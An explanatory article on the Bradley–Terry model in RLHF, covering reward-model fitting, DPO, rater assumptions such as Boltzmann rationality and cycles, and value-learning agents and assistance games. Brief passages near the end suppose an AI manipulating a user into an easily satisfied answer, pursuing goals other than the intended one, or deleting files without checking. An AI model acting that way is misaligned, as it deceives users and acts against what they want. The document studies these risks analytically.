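# The Bradley–Terry model in RLHF and what it assumes about human raters

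## How a reward model is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good response but most people can pick the better of two. Raters, usually paid contractors, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to give any response a single score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model does the scoring because no team of raters could read all the responses generated during training.

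To turn raters' choices into scores, developers usually use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has an unobserved utility, and that the larger the gap in utility between two responses, the more likely a rater is to pick the better one. What the fitted scores measure therefore depends on whether raters choose that way.

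### Collecting the comparisons

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. They fine-tuned it on example answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a system's rule of action. For a language model it is the rule that gives each possible response a probability.)

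For each of about 33,000 prompts, the team then sampled responses, mostly from the starting policy, and asked a contractor to rank four to nine of them. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, but these comparisons overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing every pair from a prompt in one training step.

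Ouyang and colleagues started with a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and had the network output a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

### The formula and the loss

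Take one prompt and write r(a) for the score of response a. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers a to b at

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero gives one half, and large positive numbers give probabilities close to 1. Because the model applies σ to the gap between two scores, that gap equals the log odds of choosing the first response over the second. If raters split 60/40 in favor of the first response, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.405.

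To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss, which for each recorded choice is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small when the chosen response already has the much higher score and large when it has the much lower one.

| Score gap, r(a) − r(b) | Predicted share choosing a | Loss if the rater chooses a | Loss if the rater chooses b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
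| 0.405 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The last two columns show why the fitted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose many raters judge the same pair and 60% choose a. With a gap of d, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, which is zero when the predicted share, σ(d), is 60%. A larger gap would lower the loss on the majority's choices but raise it by more on the minority's. Real datasets rarely have many raters judge the same pair, so the network has to estimate the frequencies from similar pairs.

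The predicted share is easy to confuse with the rate at which raters agree with one another. Contractors on InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, and two raters chose independently under the formula, that figure would mean that each picked the higher-scoring response about 84% of the time, a gap of about 1.6. (Two raters also agree when both pick the lower-scoring response.)

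The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If raters only compared responses to the same prompt, their choices therefore do not show whether a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

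### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was the usual choice for years. Human raters take no part in this stage, although a team can later collect comparisons of the improved policy's responses and refit the reward model.

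Left to maximise the score alone, the policy would drift towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, they maximise

average of r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they become more different. The KL weight λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

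This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes −λ · KL(π ‖ π*) + λ log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing here either, since Z absorbs it. Actual training only approximates π*, but the formula gives the direction in which it pushes.

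The same reward model can produce very different policies depending on λ. Suppose the starting policy produces responses a and b equally often, and raters prefer a to b 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With λ = 1, the best policy produces a 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With λ = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds of a over b become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the best policy produces a 98% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring response approaches 100%, however small its lead.

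### Dropping the separate reward model

Running PPO means keeping several large networks in play and sampling from the policy throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, comes from solving the equation for the best policy for the score:

r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z.

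Any policy is thus the best policy for some scoring of responses, and one can read the scores off the policy's own probabilities. Z is the awkward part, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is one more constant added to all the scores, and it cancels from the gap. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

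loss = −log σ( λ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − λ log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log probability ratios in place of the scores. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as or better than PPO at summarising text, holding short dialogues and controlling the sentiment of the output.

DPO needs one fewer network and a good deal less computing than RLHF with a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about raters, so a fault in that assumption affects both methods. Some later variants change the assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts the main variants by the preference model each relies on. Simple Preference Optimization, which needs no starting policy in its loss, keeps Bradley–Terry. Identity Preference Optimization replaces the log loss with a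 squared loss, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses single responses that someone has marked good or bad instead of pairs.

### Where the formula came from

The mathematics is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a person shown the same two samples on different occasions does not always choose the same one. Thurstone assumed that each sample's perceived quality varies around a typical value in a bell curve, and he calculated the distance between two typical values from how often one sample beat the other. He meant the law for a single observer judging repeatedly, but thought it safe to extend to a group as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

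The logistic version appeared a year later, when Ernst Zermelo used it to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields that use paired comparisons. The bell-curve and logistic versions usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little.

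In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about how people choose. The axiom implies that the ratio between the chances of picking a and of picking b does not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive strength, and that a person picks it with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. With two options and each strength written as e^r, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

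*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. The team fitted a reward to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which they likened to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They amended the formula to include a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. With about an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

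Other researchers then applied the method to text, first to continuing passages in a given style and to summarising. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to user requests in general. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The approach then spread quickly.

### Present use

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. When a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that must pass tests, the result of the check can serve as the reward without a reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, updated in 2026, describes preferences as useful where such checks aren't possible, as in judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. He reports that almost everyone reduces this kind of data to pairs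 of "chosen" and "rejected" responses and trains on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, even when raters gave finer answers. Early work on Anthropic's Claude, for example, had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale. Reducing such marks to a winner and a loser discards the strength of each preference.

A language model can also compare the two responses, sometimes using a rubric (a written list of criteria). This is called AI feedback. Developers can also build pairs automatically, by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction with one that ignores it. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to all these pairs, but the choices are then evidence about a language model's judgement or a program's test. The formula is unnecessary only when the judge grades each response separately and the grade itself becomes the reward.

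It is hard to establish how common each arrangement is inside the large AI companies. Raheja and Pochhi call RLHF the canonical approach and say that it underlies GPT-4 and Claude, but they are independent researchers surveying published papers, so their survey gives little information about what companies did this year. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teach reward modelling from pairwise comparisons, which shows that the method is standard but not how heavily anyone relies on it. Lambert is a better source because he commissioned human data himself while at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. He puts a typical contract for such data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. He also calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of current practice, and very few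 developers of open models release their human comparisons along with how they collected them.

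## What the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about the person choosing

A Bradley–Terry score is inferred from people's choices using a rater model, an assumption about how those choices arise from what people value. The unobserved utility behind the choices is called the latent objective. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that the papers that brought the formula into RLHF did not explain what it requires of raters, and they set out those requirements.

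With u(a) for the utility of response a, the rater model is

P(a over b) = σ(β · (u(a) − u(b))).

The choice precision β measures how strongly a difference in utility affects the rater's choices. At β = 0 the rater picks either response with equal probability, and as β grows the rater picks the response with higher utility more reliably. A reward model fitted to such choices learns r = βu, plus an arbitrary constant.

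### Six claims in one formula

The formula combines several claims about raters, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. All raters share one utility. Suppose half the raters prefer a detailed answer, with a gap of 4, and the other half prefer a short answer just as strongly. The votes split evenly and the fitted gap is 0, exactly as if nobody cared. Sun and colleagues' version does give each rater a personal bias, but it draws a fresh and independent bias for every pair. A rater who always likes short answers does not fit that description either.

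2. The utility depends only on the text that the reward model receives. A rater who knows that a ten-year-old asked the question will prefer a simpler answer than one who thinks a doctor asked it. If the data omit the asker, the reward model has to give one score for both cases. Researchers call such an omitted influence hidden context.

3. The odds depend only on the difference in utility. Take an essay and a copy with one typo corrected. Nearly every rater picks the corrected copy, say 98%, which is a gap of about 4. Now take a second essay with a different argument, which raters choose over the original half the time. By the formula, 98% of raters should also choose the corrected copy over the second essay. In practice one typo would hardly move that vote.

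4. Choice precision is the same for every pair and every rater. A spelling mistake in the first line is much easier to spot than a wrong dosage deep in a long medical answer, though it matters far less. And a rater who checks every claim will choose more sharply than one who skims.

5. Errors vanish as the gap grows. At a gap of 10 the formula predicts one wrong choice in about 22,000. A rater who clicks the wrong button once in a hundred times breaks this claim on the easiest pairs.

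6. Preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on two of three qualities. Accuracy puts the responses in the order a, b, c, brevity in the order b, c, a, and tone in the order c, a, b. The rater then picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Raheja and Pochhi attribute real cycles to the same cause, different attributes deciding different comparisons.

The formula can still be useful despite these failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating it as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process". How accurate the approximation needs to be depends on how developers use the scores.

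### The Boltzmann-rational rater

Researchers often call a rater who follows this formula Boltzmann-rational. In physics, the Boltzmann distribution makes the chance of finding a system in a given state proportional to e^(−energy/temperature). Put utility in place of minus energy, and 1/β in place of temperature, and the chance that the rater picks a becomes

e^(βu(a)) / (e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu(b))).

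Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(βu(a)) gives back the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a low β chooses between responses almost at random, just as a hot system jumps almost at random between states.

Calling this rater "rational" is generous, because it assumes that they aim at the better response and that only random noise causes their errors. A rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy makes errors that all favor confident responses, so collecting more choices does not average out these errors. Such a rater's choices might still fit the formula perfectly, but the fitted utility would then be a mixture of accuracy and confidence.

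Sun and colleagues calculated how choice precision, β, affects label accuracy when the utilities of two responses come from the same bell curve. Raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly when β times the curve's standard deviation is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2. Only this product matters, so developers can get more accurate labels by using either more precise raters or responses that vary more in utility. For the same reason, developers cannot tell a precise rater with mild preferences from an imprecise one with strong preferences by their choices alone.

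The S-shape of the curve comes from an assumption about the noise. Suppose the rater perceives each response's utility plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape with a longer tail on the high side, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Gumbel case from a wider model in which each response has its own distribution of quality scores. Assuming a Gumbel shape rules out a distribution with two peaks, which could arise when raters disagree.

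The logistic and Gaussian versions differ mainly on pairs where one response is much better than the other. If the Gaussian difference has a standard deviation of 1.7, the two curves almost coincide when the gap is small. At a gap of 2, both predict that raters will choose the worse response about 12% of the time. At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts 1 in 400 such choices and the Gaussian curve about 1 in 4,800. An observed error rate of 1 in 4,800 would therefore imply a gap of 6 under Gaussian noise but about 8.5 under logistic noise. No realistic dataset has enough votes on a single pair to show which version is right.

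### A constant rate of slips

Christiano and colleagues knew they were describing a person. They called the reward a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They let contractors mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they discarded the comparison. They also noted that their formula, which simply adds up the reward over a clip, could be read as describing someone who doesn't care when things happen in the clip.

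Their 10% chance of a random answer is the clearest evidence. A random answer picks each clip half the time, so the formula becomes

P(a over b) = 0.9 · σ(r(a) − r(b)) + 0.05.

The prediction can no longer rise above 95% or fall below 5%, which limits how much a single mistaken choice can change the scores. Under the plain formula, a mistaken choice at a gap of 10 gives a loss of 10, and the loss keeps growing with the gap. With the correction, the loss levels off at about 3, so the scores of two responses can stay far apart even if raters occasionally choose the lower-scored one.

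Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and did not estimate it. Their ablation experiments changed parts of the method one at a time but never removed the correction, so they do not show how much it helped.

InstructGPT's reward model was trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. If raters mistakenly pick the worse response in 5% of even the most obvious pairs, this loss gives every such pair a fitted reward gap of about 2.9, whether the worse response is merely poor or dangerous.

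### Why log odds must sum to zero around every loop

The ban on cycles is stricter than it sounds. The log odds of choosing a over b equal r(a) − r(b), so for any three responses

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log odds around the loop sum to zero whatever scores the network gives.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c. Each preference has log odds of 0.405, so under the Bradley–Terry model the log odds of a over c must be 0.811, which means that 69% of raters prefer a to c. If 60% prefer c to a instead, the log odds around the loop add up to 1.216 rather than the zero that the model requires, and no set of scores can reproduce the votes. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the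 reward reflects none of the three majorities.

The condition can fail even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. If 60% of raters prefer a to c, where the formula requires 69%, the loop adds up to 0.405 instead of 0. Scores can still rank the three correctly, but no set of scores will reproduce the vote percentages.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for any group of responses connected by comparisons. Scores that match the log odds exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, and those scores are unique apart from an added constant. We can find them by giving one response a score of 0 and adding up the log odds along a path of comparisons to each of the others. Every path to a response gives it the same score if every loop sums to zero.

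The loop condition helps show which departures from the formula will be visible. A single β for all pairs multiplies every log odds by the same number, so the loops still cancel, but they usually don't if β varies between pairs. Suppose a, b and c have utilities 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 for every pair, the log odds around the loop sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If raters find a and c hard to compare, and β drops to 0.5 for that pair alone, the sum becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Xing reports loops that fail to cancel in human votes on chatbots.

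A bias that depends only on the individual response, such as a preference for familiar formats, is harder to detect. It adds to each response's score, so the score differences still cancel around every loop and the comparisons don't reveal it. Votes can therefore pass the loop test perfectly while the scores measure something other than the latent objective.

Developers can seldom run the test on training data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard on which people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward-model data, a response is typically compared with only one other, so there are few loops of comparisons to check. Some InstructGPT contractors ranked nine responses, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

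### What the score could be a score of

Even when choices fit the formula perfectly, r may not be the reward that developers assume it is. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the loss "under-specified" until we specify what determines the rater's choice. They studied clips of an agent acting in a simple environment. Researchers usually assume that raters compare the total reward collected within each clip.

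Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and a rater compares two clips of two steps each. The agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips total −2, so a rater who compares totals is indifferent, although most people would pick the first. Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent loses one point for each wrong step and another for undoing it.

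In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it when the clip ends, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses points within the clip, so comparing totals favours the car that is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid-world game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. This is good evidence against total reward as a general account of what people compare, but weaker evidence about how people choose between two paragraphs of text, because the experiment did not test that.

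In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when raters compare regret but developers assume they compare reward. The fitting procedure uses a logistic function of the difference between two sums whether raters compare reward or regret, but the quantity being summed differs. When raters compare regret, the network learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, counting everything that follows.

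Often the mistake does no harm. The true advantage is 0 for the best action in every situation and negative for the rest, so an agent that maximises its sum still behaves optimally. But a learned advantage contains errors, and the agent adds them up. It can gain by repeating a loop forever if the loop's total is positive. If every loop has a negative total, the agent gains by finishing, even where it ought to carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

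Chatbot training usually scores one reply at a time and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is an unexplained choice if the score is a reward, since rewards are supposed to accumulate over a conversation. If the score is an advantage, raters have already allowed for later turns, so a clarifying question can score well because it leads to a better answer. The code is identical either way, and the distinction matters only to someone who wants to reuse the scores, for example to train a model on the long-run outcome of whole conversations.

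Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater has an implicit probability distribution p over responses and picks a over b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with p as the strength, so under this assumption the fitted score is log p plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

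If that is what the score means, always producing the top-scoring response is a mistake. A policy that matched the rater would produce responses in the rater's own proportions, p. Training with a KL penalty instead makes each response's probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy times p^(1/λ). DPO gives the same policy, unless raters are judging improvement over the starting policy, as the DPO loss assumes, in which case it recovers p exactly. The same recorded choices are compatible with both assumptions about what raters are judging.

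This interpretation works poorly for text, where a long passage has a low probability merely because it contains many words. Dumoulin and colleagues built a simulated rater from a language model trained only on long sentences, and it preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. Adjusting for length reduced that to 5%.

Their best-known example illustrates what they call annotator misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed rater and the real one. Two simulated raters judge coffees by temperature. One likes iced coffee and supplies 40% of the comparisons, while the other likes hot coffee and supplies 60%, but the data do not record who made each choice. A network trained as if one person had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

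The network had earlier recovered a two-peaked distribution with the same peaks in the same proportions. The formula therefore works for one person who enjoys both iced and hot coffee, but has difficulty with two people who each enjoy one of them. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes by fitting a model with two raters, without knowing who had made each choice. The same approach failed on a language model, where one simulated rater preferred short sentences and the other long ones.

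### Is the loss only a classifier?

One could object that none of this psychology matters, because log loss is a standard way to train any classifier, and one can train a classifier to predict which response wins without a theory of why it wins. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and that Bradley–Terry is one of several ways to do this. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from each response by itself, whether it won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's log odds as the score. They tested this method against Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, and conclude that it is a sound and more flexible alternative.

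The argument does remove the need for the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues require only that raters pick the better response more often as the gap between the responses grows, along any rising curve between 50% and 100%. The curve can level off at 95%, so the argument still holds if raters make mistakes at a constant rate.

But that is still a rater model, because it requires a single true utility and raters who choose the response with the higher utility at least half the time, whatever the size of the difference. The two coffee drinkers fail the first requirement. Raters who reliably mistake confidence for accuracy fail the second whenever the less accurate response is the more confident one.

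A reward model is also a restricted kind of classifier, because it scores each response separately and subtracts one score from the other. However much data it has, it cannot reproduce a cycle in which 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A network that takes in both responses together and outputs a probability can match any set of votes, including cycles. Subtracting scores therefore assumes that raters' majority preferences don't form cycles, whatever loss the developer uses.

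### When the order is enough and when sizes matter

Sun and colleagues are right that some uses need only the order of the scores. For example, a developer can sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same response on top.

A KL penalty changes this, because the best policy then weights each response by e^(r/λ). Suppose the starting policy produces three responses equally often, and λ = 1.

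| Scores of the three responses | Share of each under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49%, 44%, 7% |

The order is the same in both rows, but the policies are quite different.

The sizes of the scores also matter when a policy has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose one style of answering always scores 1, and a riskier style scores 2 half the time and 0 half the time. Their averages are equal. If the top score rises from 2 to 4, the riskier style has the higher average, although the three outcomes are still in the same order. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in simulated robotics, where the relative sizes of rewards were important to learning, whereas on Atari games they could reduce rewards to little more than their sign.

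Weak assumptions about raters can thus justify an order of responses, but the sizes of the reward gaps between them depend on the exact curve. A 98% vote becomes a gap of 3.9 only because the developer assumed logistic noise. The estimates are also least reliable where the gaps are largest. Moving an estimated vote from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues find the same pattern in their error bounds, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

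Even with better estimates, the meaning of a large gap would still be unclear. If 98% of raters choose the response without a typo, but only 60% choose the one without a wrong dosage, the typo gets a gap nearly ten times as large. Training with a KL penalty will then shift the policy's log odds nearly ten times as far against the typo as against the wrong dosage.

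## Does a trained reward model give an AI a goal defined by what people want?

If raters chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the fitted gaps were all the right size, developers would have an excellent scoring function. An AI system trained on it might still not aim at what people want, because RLHF involves three things that can differ. The latent objective is what the raters' choices are evidence about. The fitted reward is the network that developers estimate from those choices. The third is whatever the trained policy pursues, if it pursues anything, in situations that training did not cover.

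Suppose developers want an assistant to answer medical questions correctly. Raters cannot check every claim and tend to pick answers that cite studies, so the fitted reward partly measures citations. The policy might learn to be correct, to cite studies, or to write whatever it predicts the reward model will score highly. It might also learn a set of habits with no single aim. These possible policies would give much the same answers on most training prompts.

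### An agent that is unsure of its own objective

Well before anyone applied RLHF to language models, researchers had a design for an AI whose goal is defined by what people want. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post, compares such an AI to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The person acts on their best guess while trying to find out more. They keep the goal of helping her even as their idea of what would help changes.

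Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made this into a decision rule. He expected a reinforcement-learning agent to have reward itself as its goal, which is not what people want from it, and proposed a value-learning agent instead. This agent considers many candidate objectives. Each candidate θ has a utility function U_θ, and the agent gives each a probability based on the evidence so far. If it has to act on what it already knows, it picks the action y with the highest

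Σ_θ P(θ | evidence) · U_θ(y),

which is the average worth of the action across the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is.

The full rule looks ahead. Write h for one complete course that events might take, including everything the agent would see and do. The value of an action a is

Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_θ P(θ | h) · U_θ(h).

*Value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that under this rule the agent weights each possible future by how likely the action makes it, and judges that future by the beliefs about utility it would hold if that future happened. Because the rule uses these later beliefs, an action such as asking the user a question can be worth taking for what the agent would learn from it.

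Someone has to specify how evidence bears on the candidate objectives, and for comparisons that specification is a rater model. Suppose an agent thinks two objectives are equally likely. Under one, response a is better than b by 2, and under the other it is worse by 2. With the Bradley–Terry model and β = 1, a single vote for a raises the probability of the first objective from 50% to 88%, and a second independent vote raises it to 98%. If the raters' true β is 0.25, two votes justify only 73%, so an agent that assumed β = 1 would be almost certain on weak evidence. A value-learning agent therefore depends on its rater model just as much as a reward model does.

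Such an agent gains nothing by steering its own beliefs towards objectives that are easy to satisfy, provided it reasons by the ordinary rules of probability and its actions cannot change the objective. The product P(h | a) · P(θ | h) equals P(θ) · P(h | a, θ), so the agent judges each action by the objective that may actually be true. It learns little from the reply to a leading question. The problem arises when the designer instead defines the objective by the reply, for example as "whatever the user says at the end of the conversation". The agent can then do well by talking the user into something easy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when this happens for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

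### Assistance games

Dewey's agent treats people as a source of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person as a second player in a game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

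Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot in this game one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

In their example of the game, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

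Suppose θ = 0.52, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two. A robot that took this as a demonstration of the best thing to do, and had no prior idea of θ, would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can take that as a sign of near-indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on their own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. The same calculation for other values of θ shows that making one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

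The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters compare two responses on their own merits. But a rater who knows that an AI will learn from their choices has reason to choose the response that teaches it best, which may be a different one. Both ways of choosing can be sensible, but they call for different inferences about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that, to play optimally, the robot needs only the current state of the world and a probability for each value of θ. When learning has ended and the robot must act alone, it does best by maximising the average reward under those probabilities. This supports part of what RLHF does, because an agent that will receive no further evidence can do just as well with one fixed reward, provided that the reward is this average.

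### The argument that RLHF already works this way

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls an alignment strategy that people discussed before large language models. They would take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer a reward function that represented human values, and train an AI to maximise it. The post calls this a very naive sketch and says that people recognised many problems with it, some of which led to assistance games. RLHF replaces the record of behaviour with comparisons, and one can make the same kind of argument for it:

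1. Raters' choices are evidence about a latent objective.
2. Fitting a reward model to enough choices recovers that objective.
3. Developers train the policy on the fitted reward.
4. So the policy's goal is the latent objective.

The first premise is hard to deny, since even careless raters' choices usually reflect some of what they value. Whether the second holds depends on the rater model. In a 2023 talk, Hadfield-Menell (*Preference Learning in Alignment*) asked whether fitting a reward model to raters' choices recovers their average utility when hidden context affects those choices, and answered "not always". The argument has trouble even with a good fit, so the second premise can be granted for now.

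The third premise is true but leaves out that the policy trains against a single estimate, which stays fixed during training. The conclusion also needs another premise, that training a policy on a reward makes that reward the policy's goal. The researcher Alex Turner has made a similar objection to a broader strategy. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he divides the strategy into three steps: capturing what we want in a loss function, training the AI with it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

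### What a single fixed estimate leaves out

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear the old files from a shared drive. Response X deletes everything more than a year old. This is worth 1 if it is what the user wants, which has probability 0.8, and −10 if some of the files matter, which has probability 0.2. Response Y deletes nothing and is worth 0. The assistant can also ask which files matter before acting, which lowers the value by 0.5 because of the time and annoyance.

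| How the agent chooses | What it does | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the likeliest objective | X | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 |
| Maximises a fixed average reward for X and Y | Y | 0 |
| Maximises over objectives and future evidence | Asks, then picks X or Y | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.5 = +0.3 |

An agent that acts on the most likely objective ignores the 20% chance of a disaster. An agent that averages over the possible objectives takes that chance into account, so it never deletes anything, although the user usually wants it to. The value-learning agent does better than both because a truthful answer lets it delete the files only when that is safe. It would still ask as long as the penalty for asking was below 0.8.

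A Bradley–Terry reward model may not give even the average. Suppose that each rater knows which situation the user is in, and 80% of them see the harmless one. If they vote accordingly, X wins 80% of its comparisons with Y and gets a score 1.39 higher. The scores don't reflect the size of the possible loss, because a rater who foresees a loss of 10 has one vote, like everybody else. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces X and Y equally often, the best policy produces X about a million times as often as Y. In this case the fitted reward leads to the same act as the most likely objective.

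The value of asking depends on how accurate the answers are. If the user's answer is right 90% of the time, the average value of asking drops from 0.3 to 0.02, and below about 89% the agent should leave the files alone. If the answers are right only 80% of the time but the agent treats them as certain, it asks, acts on the answer, and gets −0.26 on average. This is worse than the agent with a fixed average reward does, so a value-learning agent with a bad rater model can do more harm than a simpler system that never asks.

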